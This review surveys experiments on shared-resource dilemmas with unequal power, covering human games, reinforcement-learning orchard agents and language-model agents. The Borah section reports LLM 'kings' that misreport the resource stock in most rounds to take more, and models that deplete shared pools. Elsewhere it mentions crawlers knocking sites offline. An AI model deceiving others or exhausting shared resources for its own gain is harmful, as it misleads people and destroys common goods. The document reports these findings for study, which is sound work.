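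Kings took much less from a pot that others had paid into than from a pool that started full. Beyond the $30 that any player could take or withhold, they took an average of 63 cents from the pot and $18 from the pool. Cox and colleagues suggest that kings responded to how generous the others seemed. Paying into an empty pot is plainly generous, but anyone who takes even a little from a full pool leaves the king with less than there was at the start. This is discouraging for fisheries and forests, where people show restraint by leaving something alone, which is easy to overlook.

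*Power Asymmetry in Repeated Play of Provision and Appropriation Games* (Cox, Sadiraj and Walker, 2022) reports that unequal power reduced what players left in or paid into a shared fund even when the game was repeated, which gave the powerful player future gains to protect. The reduction was larger when players were taking from the fund than when they were paying into it.

### Language models as kings

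Borah ran a repeated version with eleven language models in May 2026. Four agents using the same model played together for up to twelve rounds. The pool regrew as in the four-user example, but it was permanently lost if the agents left less than 12 in it. Each model played each version of the game five times. The table counts the runs in which the pool lasted all twelve rounds.

| Model | Equal users | Boss | King | King who can misreport the stock |
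|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok-4.1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All, out of 55 | 52 | 36 | 15 | 7 |

Self-interest doesn't explain these collapses, because even a completely selfish king should have kept the pool going until the last round. Borah used the payoff rule from the human experiment, so agents also earned money from whatever stayed in the pool. If the other three take 15 each, a king who empties the pool earns 25 once, while a king who takes 15 earns 20 in every round, or 240 over the whole game.

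Borah read the agents' written reasoning to find out what went wrong. GPT-4o-mini's kings calculated their payoff for the current round and ignored later rounds. In one run, the king took 72 of the remaining 78 units and ended the game in the first round. Yet the same model answered every question correctly in a separate test of how much an agent could sustainably take.

In other runs, the weaker agents caused much of the depletion. Agents running o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 often reasoned that the king would take whatever they left, so they took the maximum themselves. Agents running Llama-3.3-70B meant well but didn't adjust to a shrinking pool. After their king had cut the pool to 30, the other three took 9 each, leaving almost nothing.

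GPT-4o's kings mostly held back until the twelfth round and then took about 75, explaining that the pool no longer had a future to protect. GPT-4o's good record therefore depended partly on having many rounds left. Borah tested neutral names in place of "king" and "peasant" on only two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and the change made no real difference for either.

The boss's limit of 30 units a round made a large difference. GPT-5, Mistral-Large-3 and Gemma-3-27B sustained the pool in every run with a boss and in none with a king. Borah compares the limit to Ostrom's graduated sanctions, but the limit makes the largest takings impossible rather than penalising them. The result is therefore better evidence for restricting what a dominant user can take, for example by limiting the size of its boats or pumps, than for sanctions.

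Letting the king control information had a less certain effect on the pool's survival. In the six models that Borah studied most closely, kings announced a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds, and kings from five of the six usually understated the stock. The pool lasted 3.8 rounds on average, compared with 4.5 when the king could not misreport it, a difference that could be due to chance. The lies shifted earnings towards the king, who took a larger part of what the others had left. However, this comparison omits Gemini-3.1-Flash, whose pool survived every run with an ordinary king but collapsed after three rounds in every run with a king who could lie.

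The king moved last and knew much more than the others. They chose without seeing one another's decisions, and knew only the current stock, the round number and a history of earlier rounds. Borah's published prompts do not show whether that history included the king's takings. In the version with misreporting, the others saw the king's announcement instead of the true stock, with a warning that it might be false.

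Even an agent who knew exactly how much the king had taken could respond only by taking more. The human players couldn't impose penalties either, and neither experiment let players talk or form a coalition. The experiments therefore show what unchecked power does to a shared pool, but they don't test whether sanctions would have restrained it.

GPT-4o's kings took an average of $17.40 in the first round, much less than the roughly $48 that human kings took. Borah also concludes that GPT-4o's kings behaved most like human ones, but this relies on a human figure of $18.16, which counts only what kings took beyond the first $30. GPT-4o-mini's kings took $72.60, about one and a half times as much as human kings, not four times as the $18.16 figure would imply. These comparisons are loose because the people played one round and the models expected twelve.

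### When both sides can punish

Two experiments did let weak players punish, but only mildly. In *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2015), 120 people played 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in pairs. After each round, players could pay 1 unit to punish their partner. A strong player's punishment took 4 units from the partner, and a weak player's took 1. Everyone played one game against a player of equal strength and one against a player of the other type.

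In the earlier experiment, players could only cooperate or defect, so a punished player could not respond by cooperating a little more. In *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment* (2016), Bone, Wallace and colleagues therefore let another 120 people choose how long to cooperate, from zero to five seconds. The partner who stopped first earned a bonus. Strong players could now take 6 units from a partner for each unit they spent on punishment.

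In both games, a player gained 2 units by cheating or slightly undercutting a cooperative partner. Multiplying each fine by how often players imposed it gives the average penalty for doing so.

| In pairs of unequal strength | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong players punished a less cooperative weak partner | 59% | 41% |
| Weak players punished a less cooperative strong partner | 31% | 14% |
| Average fine for a weak player who cheated | 2.4 | 2.5 |
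| Average fine for a strong player who cheated | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Gain from cheating | 2 | 2 |

Weak players thus had a financial reason to cooperate, while strong players could cheat with almost no penalty. Weak players cooperated more with strong partners than with weak ones (77 percent of rounds versus 70 percent in the first experiment).

Punishment did not make weak players more cooperative in the next round in either experiment. Bone and colleagues suggest that the threat of punishment may have encouraged cooperation before anyone carried it out. Strong players mostly cooperated too, even though they had little to fear, and in the first experiment players who had defected were far more likely to start cooperating if their partner had cooperated. Goodwill therefore seems to have restrained strong players more than fines from weak players did.

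Weak players were also less timid than expected. In the first experiment, after a strong partner had fined them for defecting, they retaliated in about a fifth of the cases where that partner then cooperated. Bone and colleagues contrast this with cleaner fish, which work in pairs eating parasites off larger fish. Males chase females that bite the client, and the females then behave better and never retaliate. A female that fights a larger male might die, whereas the students risked only a few pence. People who depend on a powerful neighbour for work or safety may, like the fish, be less willing to retaliate.

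A weak player in a pair also has no one to form a coalition with, so these experiments can't show whether three weak players could restrain a strong one. Bone and colleagues describe a public goods experiment by Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace in which strong players contributed about as much as weak ones but punished more and earned more. Players did not know who had punished them, so they could not retaliate.

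Secrecy about earnings can also help the strong. Bone and colleagues describe another experiment in which a senior player suggested how much a junior should invest and could punish refusal. Juniors disobeyed when they knew the senior was exploiting them, but were more likely to comply when they did not fully know what the senior earned. Publishing what a dominant user takes may therefore help its neighbours resist, even if they cannot fine it.

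### Labour that the strong need

Upstream farmers on a canal can take water before it reaches farmers downstream, who cannot do the same to them. Ostrom and Gardner (1993), in *Coping with Asymmetries in the Commons*, examine how the two groups decide whether to help maintain an irrigation system, and how bargaining can leave both better off. The downstream farmers have bargaining power if the upstream farmers need their labour.

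Suppose a canal carries 100 units of water when all the farmers maintain it and 60 when only the upstream farmers do. The downstream farmers value their labor at 15 units, so they will not help for less than that. The upstream farmers can offer up to 40 units and be no worse off than if they worked alone. Any share between 15 and 40 units benefits both sides.

Now suppose the government builds a concrete dam that needs little upkeep, so the upstream farmers can keep 90 units flowing by themselves. Downstream labour would add only 10 units, which is worth less than the labour itself. The upstream farmers no longer have a reason to offer anything to the downstream farmers, who may end up with less water than they had from the leaky canal.

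During a severe drought in the Philippines, upstream *zanjeras* (irrigation societies) gave up water to those downstream, perhaps partly because they needed workers from all the societies to rebuild the brush dam.

Laboratory versions of the irrigation problem have the same two stages. *Coordination and Cooperation in Asymmetric Commons Dilemmas*, for example, describes experiments in which people first invest in shared works and then decide how much of the output to take. Herne and colleagues used this design with 168 people in Finland, in groups of three. In each of ten rounds, each player received 10 points and chose how many to put into the works. If all three put in everything, the works produced 60 points. The players then took points in a fixed order, up to 30 each, so the first two could leave the third with nothing.

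Some groups could not talk, some had a chat box, and some had a chat box with rules to give reasons, consider one another's position and show respect.

| | No talk | Free chat | Chat with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player's average contribution, out of 10 | 8.0 | 9.1 | 9.6 |
| Second player's | 6.5 | 8.5 | 9.0 |
| Third player's | 5.3 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Output, as a share of the maximum | 62% | 84% | 92% |
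| Inequality of takings (0 is equal, 1 is one player taking everything) | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

In groups that could not talk, the third players contributed much less than the first players, and the group had less water to divide. The first players took a larger share of that smaller total but earned no more points than first players in the groups that could talk.

Communication affected behaviour even though nobody could enforce a promise. Groups with discussion rules did not contribute significantly more in total than groups with free chat, but the rules narrowed the gap between the first and last players. In the groups with rules, most criticism of people who had broken an agreement came from third players, so the rules may have encouraged a mild form of shaming.

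In earlier laboratory and field experiments cited by Herne and colleagues, downstream players withheld contributions to punish upstream players for taking too much. Marco Janssen, John Anderies and Juan-Camilo Cardenas reported this in *Head-enders as Stationary Bandits in Asymmetric Commons* (2011). Upstream players could take more than an equal share, but the others stopped investing if the shares became too unequal. Like Olson's large user, an upstream farmer who stays put has to leave enough to keep the system running. The need for downstream farmers' labour limits how unequal the shares can become.

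### Leaving, joining forces and going to court

Weak users can also opt out. In the first of the two punishment experiments, weak players in unequal pairs sat out 19 percent of rounds, compared with 4 percent for strong players. When either player sat out, neither could earn anything from cooperating.

Walking away from a fishing ground is different, because it leaves more fish for the remaining boats. If one of the four users leaves the pool of 120, the dominant user can take that user's 15 units. Exit is a threat only when the strong would lose something, such as a workforce, customers or help with the dam. Being able to leave also favours users with better alternatives. The National Academies' *The Drama of the Commons* (2002) lists unequal outside earnings among the differences that can affect cooperation. A rich landowner with a business in town can still earn a living if the canal decays,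 but a tenant farmer downstream cannot.

Users who cannot leave can join forces. *Ruling the Roost* (2024) describes the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's idea of a "reverse dominance hierarchy", in which followers restrain leaders who seek too much power or wealth. Its classic example is the killing of Julius Caesar by senators who feared that he would make himself king. The members of such a coalition can each be weaker than the leader, but they have to trust one another to act at the same time. Neighbours who can meet in private and make promises are more likely to build that trust than the players in the king experiments, who could do neither.

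A court or regulator can add a penalty that the neighbours could not impose themselves. Three neighbours who can take away 18 units cannot deter a dominant user with a net gain of 30. If they can also bring a lawsuit with an even chance of a 30-unit fine, the user's expected loss rises to 33, which is just enough to deter it.

Los Angeles began diverting the streams that feed Mono Lake in 1941, and the lake shrank for decades. Conservation groups sued in 1979. The California Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that the state had to consider the harm to the lake, and in 1994 the state's water board ordered the city to let enough water through to raise the lake's level. The groups had no power over the city's water supply, but they could use a legal system that the city had to obey. The process took fifteen years, which would be too long to protect a resource that a dominant user can empty in a season.

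## How agents trained by trial and error learn to punish overuse

A software agent that starts out acting at random has to discover that heavy use ruins the resource and that penalising a rival might prevent this, whereas a fisher knows what a fine is for before anyone imposes one.

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train such agents. An agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each step, and gradually favours the actions that led to more reward. It plays the same game thousands of times, each time called an episode. Later rewards usually count for less than immediate ones, just as d reduced the value of later rounds in the pool of 120. When several agents learn together, each must also cope with rivals whose behaviour keeps changing.

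### An orchard without rules

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, built a simulated orchard that later researchers call Harvest. Twelve agents move around a grid and earn 1 point for each apple they collect. Apples grow back faster when other apples remain within two squares:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
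|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Never regrows |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 10% | 10 steps |

If the agents strip a patch completely, it stays bare until the episode ends after 1,000 steps.

Each agent can fire a beam that removes any rival in its path for 25 steps. The beam does not directly change either agent's score, but the target cannot collect apples while removed, and the shooter loses time chasing and aiming. Each agent sees only the part of the orchard in front of it, and all its rivals look alike. It acts on its current view alone, so it cannot remember which rival took too much.

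Perolat and colleagues measured four things:

- **Efficiency** is the number of apples the whole group collects per step.
- **Equality** is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. It is 1 if all agents collect the same number.
- **Sustainability** is the average step at which agents collect their apples. Steady picking gives about 500, while stripping the orchard at an even pace in the first 400 steps gives about 200.
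- **Peace** is the average number of agents in play. If the twelve agents remove one another 120 times for 25 steps each, peace is 9.

Training went through three phases. For about 900 episodes, the agents wandered around and picked what they found, and apples remained plentiful. The beam brought them no benefit, so they stopped using it. Then they became so good at picking that, at the worst point, the orchard was bare about halfway through each episode, and they collected less than half as many apples as when they had acted at random.

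From about episode 1,500, the agents learned that removing a rival with the beam when apples were scarce left more for themselves. They later fired the beam even when apples were more plentiful. Peace declined steadily, while efficiency and sustainability recovered to slightly above their original levels.

### How removing rivals saves the apples

If each of the twelve agents spends a quarter of the episode out of play, only nine are picking on average, and the apples have a better chance to regrow even though those still in play can pick as fast as they like. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents often exhausted the orchard before the end of an episode, and sustainability stayed much lower.

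A fishing fleet could get the same result if its crews kept damaging one another's boats. The beam hits agents regardless of how much they pick, so in this orchard it is not a sanction for breaking a rule. Agents can learn to use it without any idea of a fair share.

Self-interest also leads to more conflict than is good for the group. Perolat and colleagues compared groups late in training that differed in how many agents used the beam. An agent always did better by using it, so self-interested agents would all use it. But the group collected the most apples when only five of the twelve agents did.

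Exclusion also made the agents less equal. On maps where walls enclosed parts of the orchard, a region with a single entrance was easy to guard, and the first agent to learn how could take most of the apples for a long time. The others eventually caught up when all the regions were equally productive, but never did when one region was richer.

Conflict does not reliably save a resource, even in a simulation, because the recovery depends on how the agents learn. In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) reproduced the recovery with deep Q-learning, the method Perolat and colleagues had used. This method stores past experience and learns from it repeatedly. With PPO, a method that is now more common and learns only from recent behaviour, the agents stripped the orchard and never recovered, even after prolonged training. Caftory and colleagues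 suggest that once every agent is greedy, PPO has no examples of anything better to learn from.

### Why deterrence is hard to learn

Punishing a rival to deter it is worthwhile only if the rival takes less afterwards. Suppose an agent gives up one apple to chase a rival away from a thin patch, and the patch therefore yields two extra apples 100 steps later. In the orchard, each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 1 percent, so those two apples are worth 0.73 of an apple now. The chase is not worthwhile even if the agent gets both apples, and its rivals will probably pick some of them. Leaving the punishing to others, known as second-order free-riding, is therefore the easier habit to learn.

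A rival hit by the beam returns after 25 steps with much the same habits, because training changes its behaviour only gradually, over many episodes. By the time its behaviour improves, the agent that fired the beam has little chance of connecting the improvement with its own action. Agents instead learn to grab the apples that a rival would have taken, because this brings a reward within a few steps.

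The punished agent also has trouble learning, because it cannot tell what to change if rivals remove it as often for standing near apples as for taking the last one. Agents will comply only if penalties are consistent, but they have little reason to punish consistently until they see that penalties work.

### Silly rules and public records

In the early 2020s, researchers tried to help agents past this obstacle with rules and with information about punishment.

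*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) describes agents that gathered berries, some of them poisonous. The poison took effect only after a delay, so agents had trouble learning to avoid it. They did better when eating the poisonous berries was taboo and other agents punished whoever broke the taboo, because the punishment came sooner than the illness.

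The researchers then added a taboo on a harmless berry, a "silly rule" with no direct benefit. With both taboos in place, agents learned to punish and comply faster and more reliably than with the useful one alone. This advantage appeared in the middle stages of learning. An extra rule gives agents more chances to practise enforcement, and the skill carries over to the useful rule. The experiment shows how agents learn to enforce rules, but it does not test whether they can protect a shared stock, because the useful taboo protected agents from a berry that harmed whoever ate it.

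Köster and colleagues chose the taboos themselves, but Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, let the rules emerge from the agents' behaviour. Every agent received a record of each occasion when one agent could have zapped another with a beam, showing what the potential punisher saw and whether it fired. Each agent used this record to train a classifier, a program that predicted whether the group would punish what the agent was seeing.

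Agents then earned a small bonus for punishing when their classifier predicted that the group would punish, and lost twice as much when it predicted that the group would not. This solved the problem of delay by rewarding punishment immediately. A first zap froze the target for 25 steps, and a second one soon afterwards took away 10 points and removed the target from play for a while.

In one of the two games, sixteen agents ate berries that grew faster when most of the bushes were the same colour. Somebody had to replant the bushes, but each agent preferred to eat while others worked. An agent's own colour showed whether it had recently planted or only eaten, so free-riders were easy to spot. Agents with the classifier settled on one colour more often and earned more than agents without it. They didn't zap one another any less, so the improvement must have come from whom they zapped and when.

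Groups sometimes settled on blue berries, although every agent preferred either red or green. The classifiers had learned a pattern of punishment that arose early by accident, and the agents then enforced it. In the other game, where agents had to clean up pollution, learning only from punishments they had witnessed still helped, but less than learning from the full public record.

Vinitsky and colleagues also had to stop training the classifiers after a while, because with continued training earnings rose sharply and then fell. This was possibly because once agents stopped misbehaving, the classifiers got no new examples of misbehavior and forgot what to punish. A village whose patrols catch nobody for years may also forget.

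### Punishing by formula

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, avoided the problem of learning when to punish by making punishment automatic. Each agent still learns its ordinary actions by trial and error, but a fixed procedure decides whether it punishes and how severely:

1. Before the main training, the agent trains a network to predict which of another agent's possible actions would hurt it most. The network assigns each action a probability, with higher numbers for more harmful actions.
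2. An action counts as defection if its probability is higher than it would be if all actions were equally likely. With five possible actions, the threshold is 20 percent.
3. The most harmful action draws the full fine, and lesser offences draw a proportional part of it. If the worst action has a probability of 60 percent and another has 30 percent, the second draws half the fine.
4. The agent initially punishes every defection that it sees. It then lowers the chance of punishing a particular opponent according to how often earlier punishment failed to reduce that opponent's defections. If it failed in three periods out of ten, the chance is 70 percent.

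In most of their tests, punishers lost as much as they took from the target, whereas in experiments with people the target commonly loses three times what the punisher spends. Tang and colleagues calculated how large fines had to be in a public goods game with five agents. An agent that contributed 1 unit got 0.6 back, so it gained 0.4 by withholding the unit. If the other four agents all punished it, each fine had to exceed 0.1 to outweigh that gain. In simulations, fines of 0.3 or more produced full cooperation at every punishment cost tested, up to 1.4. A fine of 0.2 worked only when punishing cost 0.4 or less.

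Agents played four more games on grids. The table gives the group's total rewards before subtracting fines and the rewards agents gave up to impose them. In one comparison, an untrained network classified actions as harmful or harmless. In the other, agents punished every defection, whether or not earlier punishment had worked.

| What counted as defecting | Full method | Untrained judge | Always punish |
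|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting coins that belonged to a partner | 24.6 | 0.0 | 24.6 |
| Leaving others to clear the snow | 119.6 | 31.8 | 119.5 |
| Hunting hares alone instead of stags together | 19.0 | 0.0 | 19.0 |
| Picking berries whose harvest damaged the resource | 439.3 | 60.6 | 438.8 |

Judging harm correctly was essential. Adjusting the chance of punishment made almost no difference among agents that trained together, because they soon stopped defecting and there was little left to punish. It mattered against opponents programmed never to cooperate, where it saved the punisher from paying for fines that achieved nothing.

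Tang and colleagues also gave the competing methods a way to punish, but most of them failed to learn to punish effectively. A version of the classifier approach did especially badly in the coin game. Both agents earned a bonus for punishing, so they ended up punishing everything, and neither learned to collect coins.

The formula's good results don't show that self-interested agents will choose to enforce limits at a loss to themselves, because these agents had no choice. The method may also be less suited to gradual overuse, because it trains the network on the immediate harm an agent suffers, while taking an apple from a thinning patch does most of its damage later. A rival that takes a fair share may look harmful to a neighbour who wanted the same apple. Tang and colleagues did not test the method in the orchard.

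### Reputation in the orchard

In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) put ten agents in the orchard, each able to see five squares in every direction. An agent formed a bad opinion of any rival it saw taking one of the last two apples in view, and a good opinion of one that stood next to such an apple and left it. If it saw no apples, it lowered its opinion of every agent nearby. Firing the beam at an agent in good standing also damaged the shooter's reputation, but firing at one in bad standing did not. Each agent saw its rivals in colours that depended on its opinion of them, so it could aim at those that had taken too much.

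Agents without reputations collected up to 67 apples each early in training, but only about 50 later, as they learned to strip the orchard. Agents with reputations ended up collecting more than 110 each and fired at one another less.

Wu and Silva compared agents that kept their opinions of one another to themselves, averaged them with those of agents within five squares, or averaged them across the whole group. Sharing with everyone produced the most apples, the most sustainable harvest and the most accurate punishment, but the least equality. Wu and Silva suggest that once an agent had a bad reputation with everyone, the others kept removing it, leaving it little chance to recover. Sharing only with neighbours kept most of the gain in sustainability and avoided the loss of equality. The agents always reported their opinions honestly, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if they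 lied about rivals.

A major limitation of these results is that Wu and Silva added each agent's reputation, a number between −1 and 1, to its reward at every step. A perfect reputation was therefore worth as much as eating an apple every step, even if no agent ever fired a beam. The experiment cannot show how much of the restraint came from the threat of removal and how much from this built-in reward.

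A smaller experiment suggests that the reward mattered, though the two experiments also differed in other ways. At AI Safety Camp, a research programme, Dougherty, Greenberg and Kwiatkowski gave ten orchard agents visible reputation scores but did not add the scores to the agents' rewards. An agent's score fell when it took an apple, especially an isolated one, or fired the beam. Agents fired slightly less often, but the scores had a negligible effect on rewards, sustainability and equality. Greedier agents were not clearly hit more often. Showing agents which rivals had behaved badly was not enough to make them punish those rivals.

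### Restraint without penalties

Agents can also learn restraint without punishing anyone. Caftory and colleagues scored whole episodes by how well the group had done, and trained a program to work out which individual actions led to good scores. Agents then got their rewards from this program instead of directly from apples. One version learned to give a lower reward for eating an isolated apple, and PPO agents trained with the program no longer stripped the orchard of apples.

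*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) reports a similar benefit from building concern for others into the agents. Ordinary agents in Harvest did well early in training and then declined, while the altruistic ones improved slowly and ended near the ordinary agents' peak. Both approaches need a designer who can change every agent's rewards, so they offer no protection from an agent whose owner refuses the change.

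In *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021) gave agents a shared signal without changing their rewards. In simulated fisheries with up to 64 agents, all of them saw the same repeating sequence of arbitrary numbers. Apart from this signal, each agent saw only its own past efforts and earnings. Agents could treat the numbers like calendar dates, learning to fish on different ones or to leave the stock to recover on some. The signal raised total earnings by 258 percent on average, and the fishery survived under a wider range of conditions. The agents could avoid overuse by coordinating, but they had no way to detect or stop one that fished out of turn.

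### Agents of unequal power

These experiments mostly use agents with the same abilities. The table shows what the agents could see and do in the studies that let them punish one another.

| Study | What agents saw | Who could punish | Cost of punishing | Differences in power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perolat and colleagues | The area in front of them | Everyone, or only one agent in a separate test | Time | One agent had the only beam in the separate test |
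| Vinitsky and colleagues | Their surroundings and a record of all punishments | Everyone, at short range | Time, and points if the classifier disagreed | None, only different tastes |
| Tang and colleagues | Their surroundings and the actions of agents in view | Everyone, if the target was in view | Between 0.4 and 2.1 points for a full fine in the grid games | Some agents could damage the resource in one game |
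| Wu and Silva | Nearby squares and their opinions of rivals | Everyone | Time, and reputation if the target was in good standing | None |
| Dougherty and colleagues | The area in front of them and reputation scores | Everyone, in the trials with a beam | Time, and reputation | None |

In the separate test by Perolat and colleagues, the one agent with a beam drove the other eleven out of part of the orchard, harvested sustainably there, and collected more apples than they did. The others generally stripped the rest of the orchard. The armed agent had the same reason to protect its territory as a sole owner would, but it did not protect the rest, and the others could not fire back. Perolat and colleagues also compared the earnings of fast and slow agents in mixed groups, but did not test whether the slow ones could restrain the fast ones.

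The game with damaging berries comes closest to a test of penalties against a powerful user. Ordinary agents collected berries worth 3 points, while special agents could also pick forbidden ones worth 4. Picking a forbidden berry permanently cut the value of ordinary berries to 1 point. A full fine was 0.7 points, so two fines outweighed the extra point, and the special agents learned to leave the forbidden berries alone. This result is encouraging because a few agents could have ruined the resource for everyone. But fines hurt the special agents as much as other agents, whereas many dominant users can resist penalties or retaliate.

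The formula would also make it worthwhile to hold out against punishment. If an opponent never changes its behaviour, each new period counts as another failure, and after about ten periods the others punish only one defection in ten. This saves them money, but a dominant user that can afford the early fines can then take what it likes with little risk of punishment.

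## Whether language-model agents restrain and punish one another

Language-model agents learn what a fine is from their training text, without thousands of rounds of trial and error. That text covers fishing quotas, parking tickets and probably Ostrom's work, so the agents can explain the case for restraint before they have taken any of a shared resource. Researchers have been testing whether the agents show restraint, and whether they will give up some of their own resources to penalise those that don't.

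In 2024, Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents share a renewable resource, such as fish in a lake, and talk between rounds. Most groups failed to preserve the resource. They did better when the researchers spelled out what would happen if everyone fished heavily. Pedro Curvo and colleagues repeated the study in 2025 and extended it to other languages. Borah's groups of equals did better, but those agents also earned money from whatever they left in the pool.

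### Four agents and a power reserve

In the energy experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, four agents running the same model shared an electricity reserve. Each agent had 7.25 kWh to spare by day and needed 10 kWh at night, so together they were 11 kWh short each round. They could store their surplus, give some of it to the reserve, cut their use at night or draw on the reserve. The grid supplied anything still missing. The reserve held up to 60 kWh, started at 30 and regrew logistically, fastest when half full. Agents gained nothing from a full reserve except the chance to use it later.

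The researchers instructed each agent to keep its own supply going and warned it that heavy use could shrink the reserve for everyone, but did not ask it to cooperate. They told each agent how full the reserve was and how much it would regrow, but not what the others had taken, and the agents could not talk to each other. Each agent also made every decision from the current readings alone, so it had no record showing that the reserve was falling.

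Only the speed of regrowth varied. The table shows how far the reserve fell short of half full, on average over 24 rounds, as a share of the half-full level.

| Peak regrowth per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 | A planner deciding for all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11.00 kWh | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 10.00 kWh | 13% | 24% | 36% | 0% |
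| 9.17 kWh | 39% | 46% | 58% | 0% |

Overuse began once the agents' demand of 11 kWh exceeded what the reserve could regrow. With the slowest regrowth, the agents drained almost all of the reserve in 29 of 30 runs, typically between the 14th and 20th rounds. An empty reserve cannot regrow, and the agents never put back enough to restore it.

Very little restraint would have prevented this. At the slowest regrowth, the group's demand exceeded the sustainable take by 1.83 kWh a round, or about 0.46 kWh per agent, which is less than 5 percent of what each agent used at night.

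For the last column, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what a planner would do if it set one policy for all four users and gave each round 0.95 times the weight of the one before (a d of 0.95). The planner never let the reserve fall below half full. Four self-interested users with a d of 0.95 would also have preserved it, but with a d of 0.90 they would have drained it about as badly as Grok did.

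Self-interest alone therefore doesn't explain the overuse. The agents acted as if they gave too little weight to later rounds, but the experiment can't show why, because agents that planned poorly, misunderstood regrowth or failed to coordinate would have produced the same behavior. Longer reasoning reduced Gemini's shortfall from 46 to 10 percent but made no clear difference for the other two models.

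The agents lost little during the runs. At the slowest regrowth rate, they bought 17 to 40 kWh from the grid per run, roughly 2 to 4 percent of their night-time demand. More than 90 percent of those purchases came in the second half of the runs, which ended soon after the reserve emptied.

### Larger groups

Groups of four are small compared with the number of AI assistants that might share an online service. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions that AI companies' web crawlers, competing to download training data, have already knocked some small code-hosting sites offline.

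Querying a model for every agent in every round would be expensive, so the researchers asked each model to describe a strategy in words and then write it as code. They requested some strategies for selfish users and some for users who cared about the group. The programs then played several games, including one with a pool much like the pool of 120. If every program held back, together they took half the stock and it regrew completely, but if they all took double, they emptied the pool permanently. A program could see how many others had held back in the previous round, but not which ones, and it could not penalise anyone.

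The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the choices of model and attitude that earned others more. On a scale from 0 (the worst possible total earnings) to 100 (the best), groups of four ended up at 91 and groups of 64 at 15. In the groups of 64, about four in five users had switched to selfish instructions.

The arithmetic of s predicts this, since a selfish user in a group of 64 bears only a sixty-fourth of the damage. Chance also helps small groups, because some groups of four happen to contain only restrained members, who then earn enough for others to copy them. But the good result for small groups depended heavily on one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Its strategies made up 84 percent of that population, and in groups of four they kept the pool in good shape even when Gemini had written them for selfish users. In groups of 64, its strategies reached only about half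 of the possible score even if every user cared about the group.

### Agents that hardly adjust

In the energy experiment, agents could not see how much the others took, but this information may not help much if agents don't respond to it. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested whether they do, using a game about avoiding a shared disaster. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the total falls short of 120, a disaster may destroy everything they have left. The players know how likely that is, and they see every contribution.

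Four of the five models contributed about 2 a round, an equal share of the target, at every level of risk above zero. Four of the five also contributed when there was no risk, although the money achieved nothing. When asked in separate queries which strategy would earn more, several models answered correctly but kept contributing the same amount.

The researchers also grouped one agent with five scripted partners that never contributed, so the group could not reach the target. The agent's best choice was to contribute nothing, but no model reliably did so.

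This matters for sanctions because a fine deters only an agent that changes its behaviour when its payoffs change. A fine is unnecessary for an agent that restrains itself out of habit, and it may not change the behaviour of one that overuses the resource out of habit. Instructions did change these habits. When the researchers told agents that only their own final payoff mattered, most models contributed less at zero risk, and GPT-5.6 Luna began contributing little at low risk and its full share at high risk.

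A group of dependable agents can also be fragile. When every other member contributed exactly an equal share, one agent that stopped contributing in the last round often caused the group to miss the target. Groups that had contributed more than necessary could still reach it.

### A fishing village with fines

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, added monitoring and fines to a simulated fishing village. Ten villagers share a lake that holds up to 300 fish. In each round, a villager does the following:

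1. It decides how hard to fish. Its catch rises with its effort and with the number of fish in the lake.
2. It eats a fixed amount and dies if its savings fall below zero.
3. It can fine another villager who has broken the group's rule.
4. It compares its results with other villagers' and may imitate those who are doing better.
5. It proposes a rule for the group, and the group chooses one.

In some runs, the villagers were simple programs that inspected one another at random, sometimes fined anyone who caught more than the limit, and copied the strategies of higher earners. When the researchers switched off fines after 15 rounds, cooperation collapsed and the lake emptied sooner than in runs that kept the fines. Without fines, the villagers who fish hardest earn the most, so their strategy spreads.

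In other runs, language models played the villagers. Each model saw the others' fishing effort and earnings, and judged for itself whether anyone deserved a fine. The researchers removed the opportunity to imitate, the vote on a shared rule, or both, but they never switched off the fines.

| What villagers could do besides fining one another | Average survival |
|---|---|
| Neither imitate nor vote | 16.2 rounds |
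| Imitate | 17.6 rounds |
| Vote on a rule | 27.1 rounds |

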